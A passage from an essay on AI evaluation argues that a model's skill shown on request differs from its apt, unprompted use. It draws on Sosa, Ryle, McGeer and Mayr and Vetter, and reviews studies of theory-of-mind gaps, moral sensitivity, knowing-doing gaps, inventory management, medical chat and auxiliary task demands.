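Sosa addresses the question of when to act more directly with the example of Diana, a huntress. Unlike an archer in a competition, who has to shoot when his turn comes, Diana chooses her targets and can decide not to shoot. Sosa calls a shot "meta-apt" if it takes an appropriate amount of risk because the hunter is competent at choosing shots. Diana might choose well and still miss. A shot can also be apt even though the hunter chose it badly. For example, a hunter who has been drinking might shoot in a storm, but if he is still just sober enough and the wind happens to drop, he may hit the target through skill. Sosa calls a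 shot "fully apt" only if it succeeds through skill because the hunter judged the risk well.

Diana mainly judges whether she is likely enough to succeed, which is different from noticing that a situation calls for a capacity. A model could estimate its chances of success perfectly whenever it considered drug combinations, yet hardly ever consider drug combinations while editing letters.

Sosa's requirement that success come from competence is still useful for reading the table. RANDOM attaches warnings to 30% of letters, whatever they contain. Thirty of its warnings are correct, but none results from recognising a danger. Someone who counted only hits would give RANDOM credit for them and rank it above QUIET.

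### Ryle and McGeer on intelligent capacities

Ryle distinguished habits from what he called intelligent capacities. People acquire habits by drill, as when a recruit repeats the same movements with his rifle until he could do them in his sleep. But a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, in a high wind, can't walk by habit. He thinks about what he is doing, tests his footing and is ready for emergencies. Someone exercising an intelligent capacity is still learning from each performance, rather than copying the one before as people do in a habit.

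The philosopher Victoria McGeer developed this distinction in *Intelligent Capacities* (2018), a contribution to the debate about free will. Kasirzadeh and McGeer apply it to AI in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*. They separate the strength of a disposition from its robustness. Strength is how likely the behaviour is under the conditions that normally bring it out, and robustness is how wide a range of conditions will bring it out. A dog that nearly always sits when its master tells it to, but ignores everyone else, has a strong but not very robust disposition to sit.

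QUIET resembles this dog. It reliably gives the right answer when asked directly about two drugs, but seldom does when the same two drugs appear in a letter. Whether this narrowness matters depends on how the system is used. Kasirzadeh and McGeer point out that people may still call the dog well trained, because managing it is the master's job. Similarly, people don't fault a pocket calculator for working only when someone presses its keys.

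Skilled people deal with a huge variety of circumstances, and it seems unlikely that a brain has a response ready for each of them. Kasirzadeh and McGeer argue that skilled people keep adjusting in response to feedback, so the range of their skill grows over time. They contrast this with a rule-based chess program that keeps losing to the same strategy and never changes its play. They compare the program's ability to the fragility of glass, since both are fixed by how the thing is built. On their view, systems that learn by trial and error from rewards come closer to having skills, though many still fail when conditions change.

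Aptness does not require continual learning. A woman with a severe memory disorder might notice every discount sign she passes and work out each price correctly, without improving from week to week. Her use of arithmetic would still be apt. This matters for language models because their parameters usually stay fixed while people use them.

Habits can also be apt. The stallholder always remembered his customers' discount, though his drill worked only for prices ending in zero. An intelligent capacity in Ryle's sense therefore needs flexibility as well as aptness. Philosophers still disagree about how intelligent habits are. Huffermann (2024), in *Correcting Ryle's Mistake*, argues that Ryle was wrong to rank habits below intelligent behaviour, while Pavese (2026), in *Skill*, separates skills from habits and takes skills to be Ryle's real subject.

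### Abilities that adapt

In *Adaptive abilities*, Mayr and Vetter (2023) include timing in the definition of ability. They object that existing accounts, including the conditional analysis and Jaster's success view, cover only whether an agent tries and whether she succeeds. This leaves out what happens in between, such as when a speaker sees that time is running short and cuts part of her talk. Mayr and Vetter call this kind of adjustment adaptivity, and they extend it to whether and when a person acts, as well as how.

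On their account, an ability is a large enough set of powers that work together. Some of these powers are part of the activity itself, such as drawing a bow or shifting one's stance. Others, which they call meta-powers, organise the activity, such as monitoring progress, holding back an impulse, weighing one goal against another and stopping. An archer who could see her arrows drifting to the left but never adjusted her aim in response would have both kinds of power, but they would not work together as an ability requires.

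This account also explains why an archer can hit a target without using their ability. Charlie, a professional archer, hits the target by accident while fooling around with his bow. Anna does everything right but misses because of a gust of wind, so she uses her ability without succeeding.

Mayr and Vetter describe a compulsive birdwatcher who is good at adapting how he looks for birds but can't adapt whether he looks, so he keeps searching even in a desert with no birds. In the table's terms, he has a high false-alarm rate. They also point out that someone may be showing her ability when she holds back to wait for a better opportunity.

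If an ability strictly required adaptivity in whether and when to act, the birdwatcher would lack the ability to look for birds. That is hard to accept if he finds more birds in a wood than anyone else does. Mayr and Vetter can soften this result because they require only enough of the relevant powers and deny that there is a sharp boundary. Their account also concerns how people adapt to their own goals. A woman who prefers reading to swimming adapts well by staying out of the water, even when someone else would like her to swim. Evaluators judging a model usually care instead about the purposes of the people who rely on it.

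### The argument for requiring aptness

The case for making aptness a condition of having a capacity runs as follows:

1. To say that a system has a capacity is to license predictions about situations in which that capacity matters.
2. In many of these situations, nobody asks for the capacity by name.
3. If a system shows the capacity only when somebody asks for it, its success on request does not support predictions about those situations.
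4. The system therefore lacks the capacity, or has a narrower one.

Ryle supports the first premise. He compared statements about what someone can do to season tickets, because they entitle people to infer one fact from another. If we know that John Doe has a perfect command of French and that he read a telegram in French, we can infer that he understood it. Ryle allowed for exceptions, saying that we would not take back the claim that someone knows French just because they failed to respond while asleep or drunk, or mistranslated a highly technical treatise.

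But Ryle also gave a reason to doubt that saying something has a capacity lets us predict unprompted use. He distinguished capacities from tendencies. Someone told that "Fido tends to howl when the moon shines" can expect howling, while someone told only that "Fido can howl" just learns not to count on silence. On this view, "the model can spot dangerous drug combinations" would support a prediction about what happens if the model checks the drugs, but not about whether it will check them.

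Ryle's remarks about knots leave room for both interpretations. He wrote that to say a child can tie a reef knot is to say that she produces one nearly whenever it is required, or at least nearly whenever it is required and she is trying. The first version includes aptness, and the second is close to the conditional analysis. So the first premise is plausible, but what people can predict from a claim depends on how they understand it. A hospital that lets a model edit letters because it hears that the model can spot dangerous combinations has understood the claim as including aptness.

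The second premise depends on the use. It is true of proofreading and of medical letters, but false of a pocket calculator.

The third premise is partly empirical. If models that succeeded on request almost always succeeded unprompted too, a good exam result would be adequate evidence of both, and nobody would need a separate test of aptness. The invented table shows only that a model could succeed on request and still fail unprompted. Researchers have to find out by experiment how often this happens.

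The premises support the second half of the conclusion more strongly than the first. Someone who concluded that QUIET lacked the capacity altogether would predict that it would fail when asked about two drugs, and would be wrong 95% of the time. It is more accurate to credit QUIET with the narrower capacity to recognise dangerous combinations on request.

### The swimmer on the shore

Many people will object that the argument confuses ability with inclination. In ordinary language, a strong swimmer who spends the afternoon on the beach can still swim. In one of Ryle's examples, John Doe can swim because he has learned how and has not forgotten, which is true even on dry land. By the same reasoning, QUIET can spot dangerous combinations but seldom does. Harding and Sharadin's protocol draws a similar distinction by excluding questions on which a model did not try, such as the 60 discarded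 sums in the earlier example.

The objection is right about swimming, but people stay on the beach for different reasons. Suppose a child is drowning, and three adults who swim equally well stay on the beach. Adam sees that the child is in danger but doesn't want to get wet. Beth sees it too, but her foot is stuck between two rocks. Clara is looking straight at the child but thinks he is playing.

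Adam lacks only the inclination to help. Clara would dive in at once if she understood what she was seeing, but she fails to recognise that the child is drowning. People vary in how well they recognise drowning, and they can improve with training, so this looks much more like an ability than an inclination. Clara can certainly swim, but passing a swimming test isn't enough reason to hire her as a lifeguard.

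QUIET's silence could have any of these causes. The software may accept only the edited letter, with no room for comments, which would be an obstruction like Beth's. An evaluator can test for this by adding a comment box. The developers may instead have trained the model to do only what the user asks, which would make it unwilling, roughly as Adam is. Or the model may have failed to notice the combination.

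The last two causes are harder to separate because an instruction to check for drug interactions might remove either. An evaluator could instead invite the model to mention any concerns, using a prompt that doesn't name drugs. If the warnings then appeared, unwillingness would be the more likely explanation. This wouldn't be conclusive, because the invitation might also have led the model to read the letter more closely.

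False alarms provide another clue. Psychologists who study how people detect faint signals use a measure called *d*′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A system that becomes more willing to give warnings will have more hits and more false alarms, and *d*′ will stay about the same. If it gets better at telling dangerous letters from safe ones, *d*′ will rise. (This assumes that the apparent danger of a letter follows a bell curve, with the same spread for both kinds of letter.)

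ALERT has a *d*′ of about 3 and RANDOM has a *d*′ of zero. QUIET and NOISY both have a *d*′ of about 1, so they are about equally poor at telling the letters apart, even though they look like opposites. Encouraging QUIET to flag more letters would make it more like NOISY than like ALERT. A model that could tell the letters apart as well as ALERT but flagged very few of them might have the same 16% hit rate as QUIET, but it would give a false alarm for only about three safe letters in 100,000, compared with 2,000 for QUIET.

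A defender of the objection could reply that people sometimes fail to notice things they are able to notice. Setman (2022), in *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks*, describes an account of blame by McGeer and Philip Pettit that relies on this distinction between having a capacity and exercising it. On their account, a person is blameworthy only if she had the capacity to recognise and respond to the reasons in her situation, failed to exercise it and has no excuse. A trained lifeguard who misses a drowning child because she is looking at her phone meets these conditions. One missed child, or one missed letter, is therefore weak evidence that the capacity to notice is absent. Missing 84 letters out of 100, without distraction or obstruction, is much stronger evidence.

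An evaluator can also avoid much of the dispute by ascribing two capacities, one prompted and one unprompted. The evaluator could report that QUIET judges drug pairs correctly 95% of the time when asked, and that while editing letters it catches 16% of dangerous pairs and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. Someone who insists that the swimmer on the shore can swim can accept both statements. Jaster's success view also permits both, because on that view the relevant situations change with the speaker's purpose.

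This approach could produce an endless list of capacities, such as editing letters, summarising them and translating them. Evaluators can keep the list manageable by separating two uses only when their success rates differ enough to affect what someone would do with the system. They would no longer claim that QUIET simply lacks the capacity, but the hospital would have the information it needs.

### Measuring inclination

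If ability and inclination are distinct, it should be possible to measure them separately. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, published in February 2026, does this with an extension of item response theory, the statistical method behind many school exams. The standard formula for a capability is:

P(success) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

Here θ is the level of the capability, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *a* is how sharply the chance of success changes with θ. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success.

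Since a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak, its formula has two factors:

P(success) = *A* · σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) · σ(*a*(*u* − θ))

Now θ is the level of the propensity, and *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the band that suits the question. *A* is a scaling factor that makes the chance of success 100% in the middle of the band. For example, a model might have to choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A model that is too averse to risk will take the certain $10, and a reckless one will gamble on the $500. Only a model with a moderate attitude to risk will make the best choice, which is the 50% chance of $30.

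The researchers measured four propensities in 12 models: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a readiness to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. They used easy questions, so that wrong answers would reflect inclination more than lack of ability, and instructed each model to lean in one direction or the other to varying degrees. In most cases the measured propensity closely followed the instructions, with correlations of 0.9 or more, though several models were harder to shift on introversion. This gives some support to the swimmer objection, because the instructions changed what the models chose without changing the underlying networks.

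The researchers then tested whether propensities help to predict which questions a model will get right. They used 360 questions about short texts. The texts did not answer half of the questions, so a model had to answer some and hold back on others. One set of predictions used only the capabilities that each question required, and another also used the bands for the four propensities. The researchers scored each set by how often it gave a higher estimate to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, where chance would give 50%. With neutral instructions, adding the propensities raised the average score from 67.3% to 69.3%.

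They also tried six existing tests, including the SAT and the LSAT, two American admissions exams. Adding information about propensities to information about capabilities improved predictions slightly, by 1.9 percentage points, on tests the prediction method had not seen before. It made no detectable difference when the method had already learned from other questions in the same tests.

Aptness has features of both a capability and a propensity. Recognising a dangerous pair of drugs works like a capability, because a model can't be too good at it. Readiness to speak up works like a propensity, because a model can warn so rarely that it leaves dangers unmentioned or so often that users miss them among the false alarms. An evaluator who recorded only how often a model gave warnings would not separate its ability to recognise dangers from its readiness to mention them.

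The small gains in prediction are also a poor guide to how much aptness matters, because the questions in these tests stated the task, so the model did not have to notice a problem that nobody had mentioned. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* suggests that propensities will matter more when models work as agents on long tasks, but leaves that for later research.

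## Experiments on whether models use unprompted what they show when asked

A researcher can test for aptness by giving a model a task that calls for a capacity without naming it, then comparing the result with the model's answers to direct questions. If the model does worse on the task, repeating the task with a reminder helps show whether it did worse because nothing prompted it to use the capacity.

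### What Mary knows about the crisps

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, ran this comparison for theory of mind, the capacity to work out what other people know, want or believe. Each of their 1,147 stories is two sentences long. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model then answers three questions, each with two options:

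- **Knowledge:** Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- **Behaviour:** Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
- **Judgment:** Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

Only the knowledge question mentions what Mary is aware of, but the right answers to the other two depend on it. Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, including these six:

| Model | Knowledge | Behaviour | Judgment |
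|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

The models that scored 10% or 15% usually answered as if Mary knew about the mould. They weren't guessing, because guessing would score about 50%.

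Gu and colleagues then gave three of the models a reminder by adding the knowledge question and the model's own answer to the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour score rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, almost as high as its knowledge score, and GPT-4o's rose from 49.5% to 82.8%. Most of their mistakes about behaviour therefore seem to have come from not taking Mary's ignorance into account. On judgment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 84.1% with the reminder, but GPT-4o reached only 42.2% and Llama-3.1-405B only 25.8%. Even with the relevant fact in the prompt, those two models usually failed to answer correctly.

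Vaguer prompts helped much less. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state hardly changed the scores, and asking the models to think step by step had mixed results. In one story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When it reasoned step by step, it discussed how dangerous the snake was and gave the same answer, without addressing whether the neighbour could know the snake was there.

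The best objection is that the main character is unaware of the problem in every story, so the right answer to the knowledge question is always "no". A model that tends to answer "no" would do well without tracking beliefs. This may be why Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% on knowledge while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%. Similarly, the action in the judgment question is always reasonable, so a model that tends to call actions unreasonable would score below chance. Stories in which Mary has seen the mould would help rule out these explanations. One could also object that buying mouldy food is in a sense unreasonable whatever the buyer knows, though Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently than models do.

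### Newer tests of the same gap

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, repeated the test on three fairly small open models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on knowledge and 28.9% on behaviour. A reminder raised its behaviour score to 63.2%, and brief extra training on a solved question from a similar story raised it further, to 69.7%. Putting a solved question in the prompt, with no reminder or training, worked nearly as well for behaviour (66.0%) but lowered the judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%, so the example evidently didn't teach the model to take beliefs into account in general.

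Gu and colleagues had tested the same model on the same stories and got 88.1% for knowledge, 38.5% for behaviour and 54.6% for judgment. The gap between knowledge and behaviour was about 50 percentage points in their study and 70 in Saxena and colleagues' study. The gaps probably differ because the background conditions did. Saxena and colleagues chose whichever option the model gave the highest probability instead of having it write an answer.

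The gap also depends on the benchmark. On a set of longer stories about several characters, Saxena and colleagues found a gap of at most 8.5 points. On another set, about beliefs that change over time, Qwen-2.5-7B did 7.3 points better at applying beliefs than at identifying them. Saxena and colleagues also warn that a solved example may teach a model something new, so an improvement does not prove that the model already had the knowledge.

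*DialToM* (2026) covers stronger models and uses conversations instead of two-sentence stories. It compares questions about what a speaker had in mind with questions about how the conversation will continue. The gap between scores on the two kinds of question was statistically significant in all 42 comparisons (14 models in three domains). It was largest for DeepSeek V3 and consistently modest for Gemini 3 Pro. Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest gap in one domain, but only because it scored close to chance on both kinds of question, so the size of a gap means little without the two scores. The comparison has no reminder condition, and forecasting a conversation requires more than knowing what somebody thinks, so the results can't show whether a model failed to notice that the speaker's thoughts were relevant or noticed and still forecast wrongly.

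### Picking out what matters morally

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) use the term "moral sensitivity" for the capacity to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. Most test scenarios largely pick out these features for the model. In one, a doctor in a war-torn country has enough medicine for only one of two patients, a young child and an elderly person, and the model has to say who should get it. In a longer version of the study, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) explain that such scenarios highlight what matters by leaving out irrelevant details, using loaded verbs such as "steal" or "save", and ending with a question that presents a dilemma.

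In the first experiment, six models and a group of ordinary people responded to 12 published scenarios. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and identified any further information they would need. Another 590 people compared the responses in pairs. From these choices, the researchers calculated a score β for each model, with the human responses set at zero:

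P(an assessor prefers the model's response to the human one) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>)

GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying features, which means assessors would prefer its list about 58% of the time. No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks.

The second experiment used 12 unpublished scenarios with less loaded language and some irrelevant details. This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.14 to −0.35, so assessors would prefer its list about 41% of the time instead of 53%. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did not differ significantly from people, and neither did a group of professional philosophers. All six models still did about as well as people at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion.

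In these results, the models were weak at picking out morally relevant features rather than at reasoning about them. But the researchers had told the models to look for such features, so the experiment could not show whether a model would notice a moral problem while doing something else. Four models also beat people at identifying what else they would need to know about the published scenarios, but only Gemini 1.5 Flash did so for the new ones. This test has the same limit, because the researchers asked for the missing information in both sets of scenarios, whereas a good adviser has to realise without being asked that it is too early to give a verdict.

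The apparent decline may also have other causes. The scores are relative to human responses, and the researchers collected new responses for the second experiment, choosing the best of several for each scenario. If these were better than the first set, every model's score would have fallen even if the models did just as well as before. The new scenarios also differed from the old ones in several ways, so some of the decline could have come from the models no longer being able to rely on memorised cases, rather than from the irrelevant details.

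A follow-up by some of the same researchers reached a more favourable conclusion. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight newer models 1,000 scenarios, with and without distractions such as irrelevant details, short emotional stories and unrelated chat histories. The models listed the morally relevant features each time, and the researchers used software to measure how similar the lists were in meaning. The distractions changed how many features most models listed, but the average similarity between lists made with and without them still ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for lists from unrelated scenarios.

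This is evidence that distraction does not make newer models lose track of what a scenario is about. However, the test used only irrelevant changes, and the researchers acknowledge that a model could pass perfectly by listing the same generic features for every scenario. Unrelated scenarios are also a weak comparison. Comparing two lists for the same scenario without distractions would show how much of the remaining difference is ordinary variation. As in the earlier study, the models were asked to look for moral features.

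Hardly any research has tested moral sensitivity without this kind of help. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. Of these, 66 used fixed sets of cases, and only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. The survey found just one paper in which a model had to extract the morally relevant details from a stream of raw information.

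*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, proposes better tests. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, the paper distinguishes moral performance, or producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, or producing them based on morally relevant considerations. This definition of competence is stricter than the capacity to succeed under good conditions, because it also requires succeeding for the right reasons.

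A paper co-authored by the philosopher Joshua May proposes testing models on questions they have not seen before and repeating tests with different wording and formats. It cites research in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. It also proposes varying the details of a case. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it may be fine if the lie concerns a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. May does not believe that current systems have moral competence. The proposed tests would provide good evidence of flexibility, but testing aptness would also require tasks that involve a moral issue without mentioning it.

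### The right strategy and the wrong move

Someone who notices that her opponent in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock can predict the next move, and will also start playing paper. Van Duijn and colleagues use this example to explain the difference between "literal" theory of mind, predicting what others will do, and "functional" theory of mind, adapting one's own behaviour accordingly. With people, psychologists can often test only the first, because they can take the second for granted. *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024) describes simple cases in which open models predicted a partner's behaviour well but did not adapt to it.

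In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured this "knowing-doing gap" in a game with several buttons, each of which gives a random reward with its own average. A player who always presses the best button found so far may never discover a better one. A standard strategy is to score each button by adding a bonus to its average reward so far, with a larger bonus for buttons the player has tried less often, and to press the button with the highest score.

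The researchers told Gemma2 27B, a Google model, to write out this strategy, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. After a correct calculation, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases, it instead pressed the best button it had already tried. The model had been told to use the strategy and had just worked out the answer, so it failed to act on a result rather than failing to notice that the strategy was relevant.

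The result may not hold for newer or larger models, since Gemma2 is old and fairly small. Schmied and colleagues also narrowed the gap by training smaller Gemma2 models with rewards for good play, so it is not a fixed limit of language models. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found the same kind of gap in three classes of games with hidden information, though it was smaller in frontier models. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely closed with two possible actions and reopened with three.

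In the two-action games, a model with an accurate estimate of the hidden information only needed to compare the expected payoffs of the two actions, using figures in the prompt. The open models' internal activity often contained the hidden information even when they chose badly. They may have chosen badly because the information did not fully reach the part of the computation that selected the action.

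### Running a business for 26 weeks

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) studied a longer task with stronger models. Each model managed the stock of a simulated electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six hidden factors could cause trouble, including a congested port, a failing supplier and a sudden rise in demand. Every week the model read noisy figures, wrote an assessment of what was happening and placed an order.

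Separate scores for noticing and acting came from the written explanations and the total cost. A grader checked whether the explanations named the problems that were really occurring. The cost gave a skill score:

skill = (cost of a simple rule − cost of the model) ÷ (cost of the simple rule − cost of a reference program)

The simple rule ordered enough to restore a fixed level of stock and ignored signs of trouble. The reference program received the same figures as the model, calculated how likely each hidden problem was and looked for the cheapest response. In one run, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gave Claude a skill score of 0.26.

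| Model | Problems it named | Average skill | Runs cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The four models were almost equally good at noticing problems, but two of them cost more on average than a rule that did not detect problems at all. The models could also buy too little or too much. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly recognised that the port was congested. After two weeks with no stock left, it still ordered nothing, because it was relying on 104 units in transit that the congestion was delaying. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by buying so much extra stock and transport that it was still paying for them after the canal reopened.

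This experiment separates noticing a problem from succeeding at the task more clearly than most. But understanding a closure well enough to respond to it also means estimating how long it will last, and the reference program had the exact probabilities while the models had only a description in words. Some of the costly decisions may therefore reflect poor forecasts rather than a failure to act on what the models knew. The prompt also described the hidden factors and required a written explanation every week, so the models had more encouragement to look for trouble than a manager might get in practice.

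### Medical knowledge in a conversation

A model's capacity can also fail to produce results because someone else has to supply the information and use the answer. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever source they preferred.

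When given the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and they did no better than the control group at this or at choosing what to do. Participants often left out important symptoms, and sometimes a model mentioned the right condition but the participant did not include it in the final answer.

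The study therefore measures the success of a person and a model together. A model that misses meningitis when the user doesn't mention a stiff neck may still know that a stiff neck can be a sign of it. But a good doctor would ask about the neck, so the failure may partly be a lack of aptness in seeking information. When a model names the right condition and the user ignores it, the model has noticed the condition and succeeded in identifying it, though it might have explained itself better. The overall scores do not separate these cases. The participants were also acting out scenarios instead of describing their own symptoms, and newer models may ask better questions.

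### Hard mathematics and paid work

A recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also did much better on a test than on practical work. It scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) introduced an index that measures the share of real freelance projects in which an AI's work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best score at the time was 2.5%. Anthropic (November 2026) reported in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" that GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% on this index and its own Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

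Many of the projects, such as animations and architectural designs, call for little advanced mathematics, so GPT-6 Astra's performance on them doesn't show that it has a mathematical ability it fails to use at work. The projects require a model to interpret a client's brief, handle several kinds of file, check how the result looks and finish everything to a professional standard. They are also judged differently from FrontierMath problems, which have definite answers, because a client may reject a design for a single visible flaw.

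Failures also accumulate over a long project. If a project has 15 steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success, and one failure ruins the result, a model would complete about 21% of such projects. Raising the chance for each step to 94% would increase this to about 40%. A model could therefore score low without a serious weakness in any one capacity, and a small general improvement could nearly double its score. A different model might also score 21% because it was excellent at most projects but could not edit video.

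Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare a total score to saying that a high jumper has cleared 85% of her attempts, which does little to predict her next jump unless we know how high the bar was each time. To estimate a model's capacities separately, they rate how much each benchmark question demands of 18 capacities, including working memory and theory of mind, on a scale from 0 to 5, then look for the level at which the model starts to fail.

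Ratings of this kind for the freelance projects would help show what the failed ones have in common. However, Prunty and colleagues point out that most jobs have no suitable collection of tasks to rate. They instead asked 410 employees how important each capacity was for their work. The answers can help an employer choose which uses to try first, but they do not show how much of a capacity a system needs to do the job.

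## Failures that do not show absence, and successes reached by another route

When a capable student panics and fails an exam, few teachers conclude that she knows nothing. Researchers often judge language models more harshly. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, point out that psychologists use the distinction between performance and competence to excuse failures as well as to discount successes, while people who study language models use it almost entirely to discount successes. They suspect that this comes from a reasonable wish not to see human qualities where there are none, but they think it encourages two errors:

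- "Auxiliary oversight" is assuming that a model lacks a capacity whenever it fails a test of that capacity.
- "Mechanistic chauvinism" is assuming that a model lacks a capacity because it succeeds by a different method from the one people use.

### Failures with other causes

An auxiliary demand is something a test requires on top of the capacity in question. Hu and Frank distinguish it from difficulty in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024). Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, while turning the sums into stories adds an auxiliary demand, because a child then also has to follow the story.

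There are two ways to test whether a model can tell that "Every child has studied" is better English than "Every child have studied". One is to show it both sentences and ask it to reply "1" or "2". The other is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. The first test also requires the model to understand the instruction and connect its judgment to a number, neither of which is part of knowing grammar.

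Hu and Frank tried both methods on 13 open base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Comparing probabilities generally gave better results, and the models from two of the five families did no better than guessing when they had to answer the question. Hu and Frank found similar gaps on three other tasks, including number puzzles, where models were better at choosing an answer from a list than at producing one.

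The gaps tended to shrink as models got larger, though this trend was not statistically significant for one of the four tasks, a set of trick questions. (For example, if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, the coat costs $1.50, though many people say $3.) A demanding test can therefore exaggerate the difference between a small model and a large one. It can also make a capacity seem to emerge at a certain size when the larger models have only become better at handling the test's demands. Current chatbots have no trouble replying "1" or "2", so their testers need to look for other demands.

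Comparisons between people and models are unfair if the two face different demands. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study from 2022 in which people beat language models at matching verbs to nouns in nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had received only the sentences. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen repeated the comparison with a few examples in the models' prompts. The models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. The examples may have taught the models something instead of just explaining the task, but so may the practice that people received.

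A model may also fail because it has too little computation available when it answers. A standard language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it may be unable to solve a problem with many steps if it has to answer immediately. Writing out its reasoning gives it more computation, but also requires it to put the steps into words. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experimental model that can repeat an internal computation as many times as the tester chooses, without writing anything. In one test, someone making lamps out of glow sticks and jars needs larger jars, and the model has to fill in what is too big. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the right answer, "glow sticks", after more.

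### Two mechanisms in one network

The third source of misleading failure is interference, in which one process in a network hinders another. The best evidence comes from small networks that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Eight hours after six o'clock is two o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such networks do it. The network represents each number as a rotation around a circle, and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is a turn of 240° and 6 is a turn of 180°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. In general, with *p* hours on the clock and a whole number *k* that sets the speed of rotation, the network uses the identity

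cos(ω(*a* + *b*)) = cos(ω*a*)cos(ω*b*) − sin(ω*a*)sin(ω*b*), where ω = 2π*k*/*p*

It then gives each possible answer *c* a score based on cos(ω(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct. The network does this for several values of ω and adds the scores, which widens the gap between the correct answer and the others.

These networks first memorise the sums in their training data and do badly on new ones. Much later in training, their accuracy on new sums rises steeply, which researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the network gradually develops the general method before this rise, then removes the memorised answers. Until it does, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), "noise" from the memorised answers badly hampers the general method. A tester who saw only the wrong answers at that stage would not know that the network already had a mechanism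 for producing the right ones.

Millière and Rathkopf say that such a network has a latent competence. The network can't yet add under the domain conception of capability described earlier, which is based only on outputs. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who needs correct sums today should use the second.

Several mechanisms can coexist in a network without causing failures. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks often run multiple imperfect copies of a method side by side. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes groups of neurons whose individual errors cancel out, so the whole network adds precisely. Researchers therefore need evidence that one process is disrupting another, not just that both exist, before they blame a failure on interference.

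### Analogies with a shuffled alphabet

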